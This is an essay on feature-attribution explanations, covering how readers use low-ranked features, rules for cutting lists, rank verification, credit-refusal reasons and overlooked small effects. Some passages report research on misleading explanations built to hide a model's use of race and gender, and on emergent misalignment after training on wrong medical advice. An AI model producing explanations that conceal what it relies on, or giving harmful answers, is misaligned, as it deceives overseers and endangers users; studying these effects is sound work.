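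The improvement may come partly from seeing the same patient a third time, since no group repeated the question without new charts. Baniecki and colleagues also chose patients on whom three experts with access to all the charts agreed, which favours the final screen. The charts added new kinds of information rather than weaker features, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that more detail is always bad. Even so, 7 of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks thought that extra explanations could distract from the most important factors.

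People like longer explanations, whether or not they help. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked 216 people to choose between explanations of why someone had seen an online advertisement or been refused a loan. The explanations contained either three or six features. The estimated preferences imply that, all else equal, an average respondent would choose six features about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans. A second study with 960 people had similar results for loans, except that the difference wasn't significant for refusals of small loans.

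These are preferences on behalf of an imaginary consumer, and Ramon and colleagues point out that they didn't study the effects on behaviour. The studies still matter for deciding how long a list should be. In the bar exam experiment, the people shown the most irrelevant detail were the most satisfied with the explanation. A developer who relies on customer satisfaction would probably keep adding features long after they had stopped being useful.

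### How closely people look

Low-ranked features can only mislead people who read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The suggestion came either with no explanation or with each feature's influence shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

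Participants spent less than five seconds on this last step in 44.8% of cases. In one of the explanations, Spillner and colleagues had also hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed it. The researchers came to think that this test was unfair because it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI system agreed with it, so nobody had much reason to read on. Participants who decided quickly were no less accurate than the others.

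Participants took 54% as long when the system agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. This limits the harm that low-ranked features can do in routine cases, but it limits harm least when a decision is still open. When the system disagreed, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time (48% when it was right and 34% when it was wrong).

Explanations seemed to make people more likely to switch to the system's suggestion. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text, but these estimates are very imprecise (1.2 to 20.7 for the chart). Among people without experience of AI, text persuaded almost as many when the system was wrong (73% switched) as when it was right (77%). If people are persuaded without distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones, the length or look of an explanation may matter more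 than any feature in it.

Spillner and colleagues tested the bar charts and texts in a later round than the version without explanations, with new participants and a different AI system, so part of the difference in switching could come from those changes. The study also didn't track where people looked, so it can't show whether those who spent longer on a bar chart ever looked at its smallest bars.

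### Which decisions are most exposed

Overrating a weak feature is least likely to change a decision when the model and the reader agree and the output is far from any threshold. The hotel review has a 9.5% probability of being positive. A reader who overrates "room" tenfold, as −0.80 instead of −0.08, would in effect lower that to 4.9% and still call the review negative. If the model had given a different review a 57% probability of being positive, the same mistake would lower it to 40% and reverse the label.

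Weak features are more likely to change a decision when the reader disagrees with the model, because people then spend longer on the explanation and are more likely to look for a reason to keep or change their view. The employment counsellors lost the most accuracy when they overrode the model after seeing a feature that conflicted with their beliefs. Professionals with strong opinions and the authority to overrule a model may therefore be at greater risk than the online workers in most of these experiments, who knew little about the subject and had little at stake. This conclusion is extrapolated from one field experiment about a feature in the top six.

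Some decisions are about the features themselves, so a weak feature can mislead people even when the model's output is far from the threshold. A hotel owner might use the list to decide what to improve, and renovate the rooms because "room" came fifth. An auditor might look for any sign that a lending model uses gender, and treat a score of 0.01 as proof when it is only noise or correlation. The auditor can't ignore small scores either, because a forbidden feature may matter legally even if its effect is slight. None of these experiments measured such decisions, although they are the ones that a single low-ranked feature could most easily determine.

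## Where should the list be cut?

A cut-off decides which features a list shows or labels as important. It can be based on the number of features, their share of the total score, or how large their scores are relative to the largest score or to the noise in the calculation. For the hotel review, each of these methods can produce the same four-word list, but a small change in the setting often adds "room" as a fifth word.

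The scores in the hotel example were exact. To bring in noise, suppose that each one instead has a standard error of 0.06, as in the earlier example with 100 samples and a standard deviation of 0.6. (In an additive model, this variation would come from the random values that replace missing words.)

### Four simple rules

The simplest rule is to show a fixed number of features. Four is the right number for this review, because the fifth feature is "room", but nobody can know that before seeing the scores. A fixed number can also cover much more of the total attribution in some cases than in others. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) ranked a language model's internal components, not its inputs, and kept the top 100 in each layer. In most layers these accounted for 75–85% of the total attribution, and another 100 would typically have added only 5–10%. In the earliest layer, they accounted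 for only about 30%.

A rule based on shares adapts to each case. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proposes keeping just enough features to explain at least a fraction τ of the total. If α₁ is the largest absolute score, α₂ the next largest, and so on down to α_d, the list keeps the smallest k for which

$$\frac{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_k}{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_d}\ \ge\ \tau$$

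In the hotel review, "filthy" accounts for 52% of the total absolute score. Adding "cold" brings the share to 72%, "friendly" to 88% and "but" to 94%, so a 90% threshold keeps four words.

Two other rules set a minimum score. One keeps every word that scores at least a tenth as much as the top word, a cutoff of 0.21 here. The other keeps every word whose score is more than two standard errors from zero, a cutoff of 0.12. Both keep the same four words. The table shows what happens when the settings change.

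| Rule | Setting | Words kept | Another setting | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 5 | 5, with "room" | 3 | 3 |
| Share of total absolute score | 90% | 4 | 95% | 5, with "room" |
| Fraction of the largest score | 1/10 | 4 | 1/5 | 3 |
| Two standard errors | 100 samples | 4 | 400 samples | 5, with "room" |

The rules agree on four words because the scores fall sharply from 0.25 for "but" to 0.08 for "room". They disagree when there is no such gap. If all ten words in another review scored 0.05, the fixed-number rule would keep an arbitrary five, the 90% rule would keep nine, the one-tenth rule would keep all ten, and the two-standard-error rule would keep none. Removing any one of these words would change the probability by at most 1.3 percentage points. The 90% and one-tenth rules compare scores only with each other, so they always keep some features, even when none is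 important.

The two-standard-error rule has a different problem, which is that taking more samples makes the list longer. With 10,000 samples per word, the standard error would fall to 0.006 and nine of the ten words would pass, even though the model and the review would be the same.

There is little evidence about which rule serves readers best. *ADAG* (2026) had a language model write descriptions from example texts with some tokens highlighted, and compared two rules for choosing those tokens. One took a fixed number of top scores across the dataset. The other used the highest percentile that still left at least k distinct strings highlighted. The percentile rule with k = 1, the most sparing setting, produced the descriptions with the best automated scores. This favours short lists, but the reader was a language model, and people may need something different.

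### Verifying an order or a set

Checking each score separately against its noise also produces false alarms. If a text had 100 words whose true score is 0, an average of four or five would have estimated scores more than two standard errors from zero.

Goldwasser and Hooker instead test whether the features at the top of a list really outrank those below. They use a method that Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, developed for any set of normally distributed estimates. When all the standard errors are equal, it reduces to a simple z-test between two words, i and j:

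$$z=\frac{|\hat\phi_i|-|\hat\phi_j|}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the estimated sizes of the scores, and s is the standard error of each. In the hotel example, the denominator is always 0.085.

For a 5% error rate, z must exceed 1.96. A test of whether a word chosen in advance outranks another would normally need only 1.64, but here the tool picks the leading word after computing the scores. If two words have the same true score, one of them will lead by more than 1.64 standard errors in 10% of runs and by more than 1.96 in 5%.

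Goldwasser and Hooker use this comparison in two procedures. To verify an order, they compare the top feature with every feature below it. If every comparison passes, they do the same for the second feature, then the third, and stop at the first failure. To verify a set, they choose its size in advance and compare every feature inside it with every feature outside it, ignoring the order within the set. The set is verified only if every comparison passes.

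When standard errors are equal, a word is always hardest to distinguish from the one with the closest score, so the hotel review needs only a few comparisons. The last column of the table shows how many samples per word each comparison would need, using the formula explained below.

| Comparison | Gap | z | Samples needed per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "filthy" and "cold" | 1.30 | 15.3 | 2 |
| "cold" and "friendly" | 0.15 | 1.8 | 123 |
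| "friendly" and "but" | 0.40 | 4.7 | 18 |
| "but" and "room" | 0.17 | 2.0 | 96 |
| "room" and "staff" | 0.03 | 0.4 | about 3,070 |
| "staff" and "was" | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 27,700 |

The order procedure verifies "filthy" and then stops, because "cold" doesn't lead "friendly" by enough. It never compares "friendly" with "but", although the gap between them is clear. The set of four words passes, since its weakest comparison, "but" against "room", is at 2.0. So we can say that these four words outrank the other six, but not that "cold" mattered more than "friendly".

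The set only barely passes. Even if the scores in the table are exactly right, it would pass in a second run of 100 samples no more than about half the time. A set of three would be much safer, with a z of 4.7. The guarantee also holds only if the size of the set was fixed beforehand, so it would not cover someone who chose four after noticing the drop below "but". If the error rate were 10% instead of 5%, the threshold would fall to 1.64 and the order of all four words would pass.

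The set procedure doesn't need a stricter threshold to account for its many comparisons, because it makes a single claim, which is false only if some word in the set doesn't belong there. If there is such a word, the procedure can make the false claim only by wrongly passing that particular word, and the chance of this is at most 5%. The simplest correction for all 45 pairs of words would raise the threshold to about 3.3, and the set of four would fail.

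Other researchers have also found it easier to establish sets of features than their order. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which deals with uncertainty in the values stored in a decision tree, describes cases where two features can't be ranked against each other but both certainly outrank a third. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses repeated runs to find groups of features that stand clearly above the rest. A list could reflect these results by showing tiers instead of numbered ranks.

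### When a low-ranked score is the noisiest

The simple z-test can fail badly when some scores are noisier than others. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker give an example with five quantities, in which the one with the highest true value is very noisy and happens to rank below third. Comparing only the top two gives a p-value of 2 in a billion, even though the top-ranked quantity does not have the highest true value. In that setting, the comparison declares a false winner at least 34% of the time instead of 5%. Their full test compares the top-ranked quantity with all the others and gives a p-value of 0.42.

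This matters especially for low-ranked features. Suppose "staff" had a standard error of 0.50 instead of 0.06. Its score of +0.05 would still put it sixth, and "but" would still beat "room". But z for "but" against "staff" would be only 0.4, so the set of four would fail because of a word that looks unimportant. For one person in the Adult Census Income data, Goldwasser and Hooker found that low scores generally had low variance, but the features in eighth and eleventh place were unusually noisy.

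The tests assume that the scores are independent of each other, which is slightly wrong for KernelSHAP because it estimates all the scores from the same samples. The tests also flip the sign of negative estimates to get absolute scores, which ignores the possibility that a true score has the opposite sign from its estimate. That is reasonable for "filthy" but less so for a low-ranked word with a large standard error.

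### How many ranks survive

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets. They picked 30 inputs from each dataset and ran both Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP 50 times on every input. They treated the most frequent ranking as the ground truth. The error rate never exceeded the permitted rate, even on the worst input. When the permitted rate was 5%, the worst inputs had errors in 4% of runs.

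For more than a quarter of the inputs in the German Credit data, which has 20 features describing loan applicants, the tests couldn't verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified ranks was one, rising to two when the permitted error rate was 20%. The best case was six. These runs used the standard number of samples in the SHAP software, so most of the order in an ordinary 20-item list for this model would have been unverified. The order may still have been right, but one run couldn't confirm it.

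*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), another study of SHAP's instability, suggests that the set of top features can be more stable than this. It defines a "stable core" of features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs. For the median German Credit applicant, the core contained three features, though one configuration with only 100 samples produced a case with no core. The study presents the four-in-five rule as an illustration, not a validated threshold. Being in the core also doesn't show that a feature has a large effect, since a feature can rank third in every run with a negligible score.

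More sampling can resolve close contests. From the z-test, Goldwasser and Hooker derive an estimate of how many samples two features need:

$$n'=\left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2)$$

Here σ̃ is the standard deviation of the individual samples, 0.6 in the hotel example, and the scores are absolute. Ordering "cold" and "friendly" takes 1.96² × 0.72/0.15², or about 123 samples per word. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so "room" and "staff", whose scores are closer together, need about 3,070. The smallest numbers in the table aren't realistic, since the normal approximation needs about 30 samples. The formula also places the expected gap at the threshold, so even with the calculated number of samples, the test would fail about half the time.

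The StableSHAP algorithm works in rounds, starting with 100 samples per feature. When a comparison between two features fails, it discards their samples and draws a new batch of a calculated size. It can't keep adding samples until the comparison passes, because repeated checking would make a pass by chance more likely. Another algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, keeps its samples but requires stronger evidence. Across five datasets and two error rates, SPRT-SHAP failed to verify the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings, but verified which features were in the top five in all ten, for inputs where it could reliably reach a result.

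StableSHAP saves time by estimating most low-ranked features only roughly. This is sensible if the list stops at the cut-off. If a tool prints the whole list, the scores below the cut-off will be among the least precise, and an ordinary bar chart would not show this.

### A noise test and a minimum effect

A score can be clearly different from zero and still be negligible. With 10,000 samples, the −0.08 for "room" would be 13 standard errors from zero, but the word's effect would be just as small. Using 3,070 samples per word to establish that "room" outranks "staff" would not help the hotel's owner, because neither word matters.

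In Patel's experiment on binning ages, nearly all the differences were statistically significant, most with p-values below 0.001, because each tool behaved so consistently across 120 people that even tiny shifts were detectable. Patel therefore judges the shifts by their size, by how they compare with the noise between runs, and by whether they change the ranking.

A useful cut-off therefore needs a minimum effect as well as a noise test. For the hotel's owner, the minimum was two percentage points. At this review's probability of 9.5%, removing a word changes the output by at least that much if its score is below −0.21 or above +0.26. Each estimated score also has a range of about ±0.12, or two standard errors. Comparing the ranges with the limits gives three possible results:

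| Range of the score | Result | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely beyond a limit | Main driver | "filthy", "cold", "friendly" |
| Entirely between the limits | Negligible | "room", "staff", "was", "the", "and", "were" |
| Crosses a limit | Undecided | "but" |

"But" passed all the other tests, but its range runs from −0.37 to −0.13, so its true effect could be smaller than the owner's minimum. If the estimate of −0.25 is right, settling the question would take about 1,000 samples. The range for "room" reaches −0.20, just inside the limit, so it is closer to being kept than you would expect from its rank. But 100 samples are enough to dismiss it, so there is no need to take the 3,070 required to find its exact place.

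These ranges treat each word separately, so a long list would need wider ones to keep the overall error rate down. Someone also has to choose a minimum effect, and people with different decisions to make may reasonably choose different ones. Choosing a minimum effect is still better than choosing a fixed number of words, because a word count doesn't show what the cutoff means for the output. The model may still use a feature that is negligible in this sense. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP values are zero throughout the data.

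### Testing a cut by removal

All these rules rely on the scores, so mistakes in the scores also affect where the list is cut. A more direct check is to run the model on only the features the list keeps and see whether the output stays the same. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies this idea to images, looking for the smallest top-scoring part of a picture that preserves the classifier's original label.

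For the hotel review, preserving the label takes just one word. With "filthy" alone, the output is 0.30 − 2.10 = −1.80, a 14.2% probability of "positive", which is still negative. But this test would discard "cold", whose removal from the full review doubles the probability from 9.5% to 19.0%. Requiring the probability to stay within two percentage points is stricter and gives the familiar four words:

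| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | Distance from 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| "filthy" | 14.2% | 4.7 points |
| "filthy", "cold" | 6.9% | 2.6 points |
| "filthy", "cold", "friendly" | 12.5% | 2.9 points |
| "filthy", "cold", "friendly", "but" | 10.0% | 0.5 points |

Adding "friendly" moves the probability slightly further from its original value, because positive and negative scores partly cancel. A search that stops at the first list within the tolerance can therefore stop too early. With a tolerance of 2.7 points, it would keep only "filthy" and "cold" and leave out a word that matters.

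Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, applied a removal test to language models. One prompt was "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", which the model completed with "basketball". They removed the lowest-ranked tokens one at a time until the rest no longer led to the right answer, and recorded the share of tokens left. A smaller share means the attribution method ranked the necessary tokens nearer the top. Occlusion, which scores a token by hiding it and measuring the change in output, needed the fewest tokens. LIME and the paper's own method, Noiser, came next, with nearly equal results.

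Another test always kept the top-ranked half of the words. On average across six models, the half chosen by occlusion was enough for the right answer in 51% of cases, compared with 45% for Noiser, 39% for LIME and 22% for a gradient-based version of SHAP. So on these prompts, cutting the lower half lost the right answer about half the time even with the best method. The lower-ranked words may have mattered, or the methods may have ranked important words too low.

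However, a much larger judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered from the remaining words instead of the model being explained. It might answer "basketball" from "LeBron" alone when the smaller model had needed more of the sentence, or fail on words that the smaller model could have used. The test shows whether a list contains enough information for a capable model, which is useful, but it doesn't show which words the explained model relied on. If the test is used to set a cut-off, the explained model should do the second run.

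*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence by removing sources from the same model's input. One of its measures is how much the log-probability of the model's answer falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. In the hotel review, removing the top four words would lower the log-probability of "negative" by 0.73, and removing the other six would lower it by 0.005.

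Directly measuring the effect of removing parts of an input means running the model many times for every input. AT2 instead learns to predict the effect from the model's attention weights. It trains on 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each, and then scores a new input in less than half the time the model takes to run once.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used the scores to cut the input. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset needs information from two passages, which are mixed in with several irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and asking the model again improved its answers on average over 4,000 questions. This worked better than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 removals per question. Giving the model only the two relevant passages also worked better than giving it every passage, so part of the benefit probably came from removing distractions.

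This supports cutting low-ranked material from a model's input, which is different from leaving it out of an explanation. If the answers improve after the cut, the low-ranked passages together must have affected them, even if each seemed to matter little. An explanation of the original answer that left them out would miss that effect. A removal test for a list should therefore remove everything below the cut at once. In the hotel review, doing so changes the probability by only half a point, so the cut after "but" passes the test.

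### Four reasons for refusing credit

US lenders had to decide where to cut a list of reasons long before SHAP existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives people who are refused credit a right to know the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says lenders should give the "principal reasons". It sets no number, but says that disclosing more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

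The commentary suggests four as the most reasons likely to help a reader, but offers no evidence for that number. Four is neither a quota nor a strict limit, because the commentary also requires lenders to disclose every factor that was a principal reason. A related rule, on explaining the credit score itself, does limit the key factors to four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB warns that listing those factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

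Treating four as a quota would bring back the problem with "room". Reasons for a refusal include only factors that counted against the applicant. In the hotel example, the four reasons for the label "negative" would be "filthy", "cold", "but" and "room", because "friendly" counted the other way. A lender's software that always prints four reasons could likewise add a negligible one to a short list of real reasons.

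The commentary also describes how a lender with a points-based scoring system may choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. In an additive scoring system, that shortfall equals the size of the factor's SHAP value, with all applicants as the baseline. The lender can also compare the applicant with people who passed by a small margin.

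The two methods can rank the same factors differently. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 20 for existing debts. If the averages for all applicants are 25 and 30, the applicant falls short by 15 points on residence and 10 on debts, so residence ranks first. If the averages for people who barely passed are 12 and 28, the shortfalls are 2 and 8, so debts rank first and residence might drop off the list. The second comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them from getting a loan.

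The CFPB changed Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists changes on unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none on the number of reasons.

### Pruning attribution graphs

AI researchers face a much longer list when they explain a language model through its internal components. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, whose nodes are mainly input tokens, active internal components and possible outputs. Each connection shows how strongly one node directly affects another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the Anthropic researchers prune the graph before anyone reads it.

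The pruning is a share rule that also counts indirect effects. The algorithm takes the absolute strength of every connection and rescales the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm then adds up each node's influence on the possible outputs, giving more weight to more probable ones, sorts the nodes, and keeps those responsible for about 80% of the influence. Among the remaining connections, it keeps those responsible for about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the connections, though that can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

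Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. To check the influence measure behind the thresholds, they switched off each component in turn on 20 prompts and found that its influence predicted the change in the model's output better than two simpler measures did. They also tested pairs of components, and in the examples they plotted, few pairs with a low influence score showed a large effect. This is direct evidence that low scores in these graphs usually mean small effects, but it concerns internal components, not words.

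The word "National" was an exception. Given the start of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the model correctly continued with "DAG", but "National" had minimal influence on that output in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which their method doesn't explain. If so, the scores leave out that influence, and changing the threshold can't recover it.

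The details of a share rule also matter more for short lists. The published pseudocode keeps nodes until another would push their cumulative share above the 80% threshold. With thousands of nodes, this gives almost the same result as a rule that keeps at least 80%. In the hotel review, it would keep only "filthy" and "cold", which have 72% of the total, while the "at least 80%" rule would also keep "friendly", bringing the share to 88%.

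Anthropic released its tools for making these graphs in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version, where users can change the pruning settings for their own prompts (Neuronpedia, *The Residual Stream*). They can therefore check whether a conclusion holds at a different threshold, which readers of a fixed ten-word list cannot do.

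## When does leaving out low-ranked features mislead?

Leaving out low-ranked features can mislead when their small scores matter to the reader, either individually or together. A lender's use of gender can be unlawful even if it barely changes any prediction, and thousands of tiny scores can add up to a large one. A feature can also score low because several others give the model the same information.

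### Forbidden features

Suppose a lender's additive model subtracts 0.05 from the log-odds of repayment for every woman, and the lender approves anyone whose log-odds are at least 0. If half of all applicants are women, gender gets a SHAP score of −0.025 for each woman, because SHAP compares her with the average applicant. In the hotel review, a score of that size would rank ninth. But the deduction makes the lender refuse every woman whose log-odds would otherwise have been between 0 and 0.05. If 100,000 women apply, and their log-odds before the deduction are spread evenly from −2 to +2, the lender refuses 1,250 of them because of their gender. A list of the top four reasons would almost certainly leave out gender for all 1,250.

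Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe common fairness criteria as requiring that a protected attribute be irrelevant in some exact sense. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. The lender's deduction violates counterfactual fairness however small it is, but it might satisfy demographic parity if women's other features happened to make up the difference exactly.

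Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what people conclude when an explanation doesn't mention race and gender. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most strongly to race and gender, and favored earlier jail terms and missed court dates most strongly. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates. They showed 41 of the students either the classifier's own rules or one of three sets of rules that imitated it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

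| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Match with classifier | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier after seeing the last set of rules as after seeing its real ones. That figure is imprecise because only about ten students saw each version, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

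Lakkaraju and Bastani built the last two sets of rules to mislead. Their algorithm kept race and gender out of the rules, which could still match the classifier closely because other features correlate with both. A cut-off that dropped only low-ranked features would have kept race, since the classifier first checked whether the defendant was African American. The study is therefore not evidence about low-ranked features or ranked lists. But the students took the absence of race and gender as a reason to trust the model, and a reader of a list that drops gender at −0.025 could easily do the same, even though nobody meant to deceive them.

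To avoid cherry-picking, a developer also has to choose the cut-off before seeing the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different outcome. When several are available, someone can make a decision look justified by picking one that omits sensitive attributes. A lender who sees that gender ranks sixth and then decides to show five features does much the same thing.

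### Many small scores

Suppose a model with a baseline of 0 reads a prompt of 2,010 tokens. Ten tokens score −0.20 each, and the other 2,000 score +0.002 each. A list of the top ten shows only negative scores, which sum to −2.0 and suggest a probability of 12%. But the other 2,000 scores sum to +4.0, so the actual output is +2.0, a probability of 88%, even though removing any one of those 2,000 tokens would change the probability by only about 0.02 percentage points.

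Many small scores add up to a large total only if most of them have the same sign. If 2,000 scores of size 0.002 were each equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, their sum would typically be about 0.002 × √2,000, or 0.09. Scores probably share a sign most often when they reflect something spread over the whole text, such as its tone.

Low-scoring tokens can together hold a large share of the total score. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad data, here wrong medical advice, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects too. It scored each of the 409,330 tokens in the training answers by how much the training had raised its log-probability. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the top 1% of tokens held 9.6% of the total, the top 5% held 32.4% and the top 10% held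 50.5%, which left nearly half to the other 90%. These are tokens in training data, not in a prompt, and the shares count only positive scores, so the division could be quite different in an explanation of a single output.

Masud and Parvez also tested what the low-scoring tokens could do alone. They trained a smaller Llama model on the same text, but set it to learn nothing from the top-scoring 40% of tokens. It gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after full training and 8.0% when they excluded a random 40% instead. So the lowest-scoring 60% produced almost none of the harmful behaviour. This doesn't show that all the tokens below the top tenth had so little effect, and they ran each version only once. The low-scoring tokens did teach the model other things, so whether they were negligible depended on the behaviour in question. Compared with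 random exclusion, excluding the top-scoring tokens made the model much worse at predicting words of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", but only slightly worse at predicting medical vocabulary.

### Several sufficient reasons

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) warns that methods that test one cause at a time will systematically miss causes when several would each have been enough to produce the effect, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Overdetermination also lowers Shapley values, but in a different way.

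Take a model that outputs 1 if at least one of m cues is present, and 0 otherwise. All m cues are present, and the reference point has none. In any order of arrival, the first cue raises the output from 0 to 1 and the others add nothing. Each cue comes first in 1/m of the orders, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\frac1m(1-0)+\frac{m-1}{m}(1-1)=\frac1m$$

If m is at least 2, removing one cue changes nothing, because another is still there. Removing an unused feature also changes nothing, but a cue and an unused feature have different effects when each is the only feature present.

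| Feature | Shapley value | Change if removed alone | Output with only this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only cue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of 2 cues | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| One of 20 cues | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Unused feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the hotel model lowers the log-odds by 2.10 if a guest complains about dirt, however many words the complaint takes. In a longer review with eleven words about dirt, each would score −0.19. The owner's minimum of two percentage points corresponded to a score of −0.21, so the list would leave out all eleven words, and the owner wouldn't learn that dirt was the main reason for the label.

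*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that switching off one unit that distinguished function words from content words changed a language model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log-probability. Removing the distinction from every unit that carried it did 148 times as much damage as removing a random pattern of the same size. According to the paper, switching off one unit had little effect because other units carried the same distinction, not because the distinction was irrelevant.

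Real documents also repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents for which earlier researchers had marked the source of each answer. In their main test sample, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that the document also stated elsewhere. Among questions about financial reports, 54% did. They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked the marked passage or chart. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of them correctly, but only 53% when every known copy was masked as well. Across four models, 41–56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the first masking but not after the second.

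There were only 25 to 32 such questions per model, and the researchers masked parts of pages without ranking any features. Still, an explanation that scored each part by removing it alone would have ranked many of these charts and passages near the bottom. Yuan and colleagues point out that even masking every copy can't show which one the model read. *Cited but Unused* (2026) also found that removing passages reveals little about where a language model's claims came from, since a model can often repeat a claim from another passage or from memory. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

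Copies of an important feature can lower its score even if the model ignores them. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove this for SHAP with conditional expectations. If m features carry the same information and the model uses only one, each gets 1/m of the score that the used feature would get alone. When they added an exact copy of each of 20 features to a malware detector's data, the originals' total score fell by 49.5%, almost exactly the predicted half, and accuracy stayed the same. With up to 100 copies, the loss mostly stayed between 40% and 50% instead of approaching 100%. They attribute this to how the detector's decision trees chose between originals and copies, which suggests that the model was trained on the copies and used some of them. If so, part of the copies' score correctly reflected the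 model's use of them.

A list may do the most harm when it keeps one sufficient reason for a decision and drops another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has high debts or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. The two reasons get equal scores, so a list with space for one drops the other arbitrarily. If the list shows only the debts, the applicant could pay them off, apply again, and be refused for the short credit history. Running the model on only the listed feature would not reveal the omission, because high debts alone are enough for a refusal. Covert and colleagues warn that methods which select a set of features can mislead people by keeping just one of a correlated group. For a model with two sufficient pathways, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the explanation should say "either pathway suffices".

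### Faint traces of a fault

A developer looking for faults may care most about features that should have no effect. Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a security analyst who needs to know whether a malware detector has learned how malicious software behaves or only the quirks of one dataset.

A serious fault in a model can have a tiny score in almost every explanation. Suppose 98% of a hospital's scans come from scanner A and 2% from scanner B, and an additive model adds 1.5 to the log-odds of disease for any scan from B. The scanner feature's score is 1.5 × (0 − 0.02), or −0.03, for a patient scanned on A, and 1.5 × (1 − 0.02), or +1.47, for a patient scanned on B. A developer who reads 20 random explanations has a 67% chance of seeing only patients scanned on A. In those explanations, the −0.03 is the only sign of the fault, and almost any cut-off would remove it. If the hospital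 later replaced scanner A with a second scanner B, the fault would affect every patient.

A score of −0.03 is a reason to check whether the model uses the scanner label, but it isn't proof, since noise or correlation can also produce such a score. Mohseni and colleagues show that when scores are computed with conditional expectations, the score of an unused feature can change sign from one dataset to another for the same model. The developer can find out whether the model uses the label by changing it on a few scans and running the model again. In this example, each change would shift the log-odds by 1.5, whatever the feature's rank.

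### Would a longer list help?

A full list would show gender at −0.025 and the scanner at −0.03, but only to someone who read that far down. It would help much less with small scores that add up, because readers won't sum 2,000 of them by eye. SHAP scores and the baseline add up to the output, so the total of the omitted scores is the output minus the baseline and the displayed scores. In the example, that is 2.0 − 0 − (−2.0), or +4.0, and this total is more informative than 2,000 extra rows. It can still hide large positive and negative scores that cancel out.

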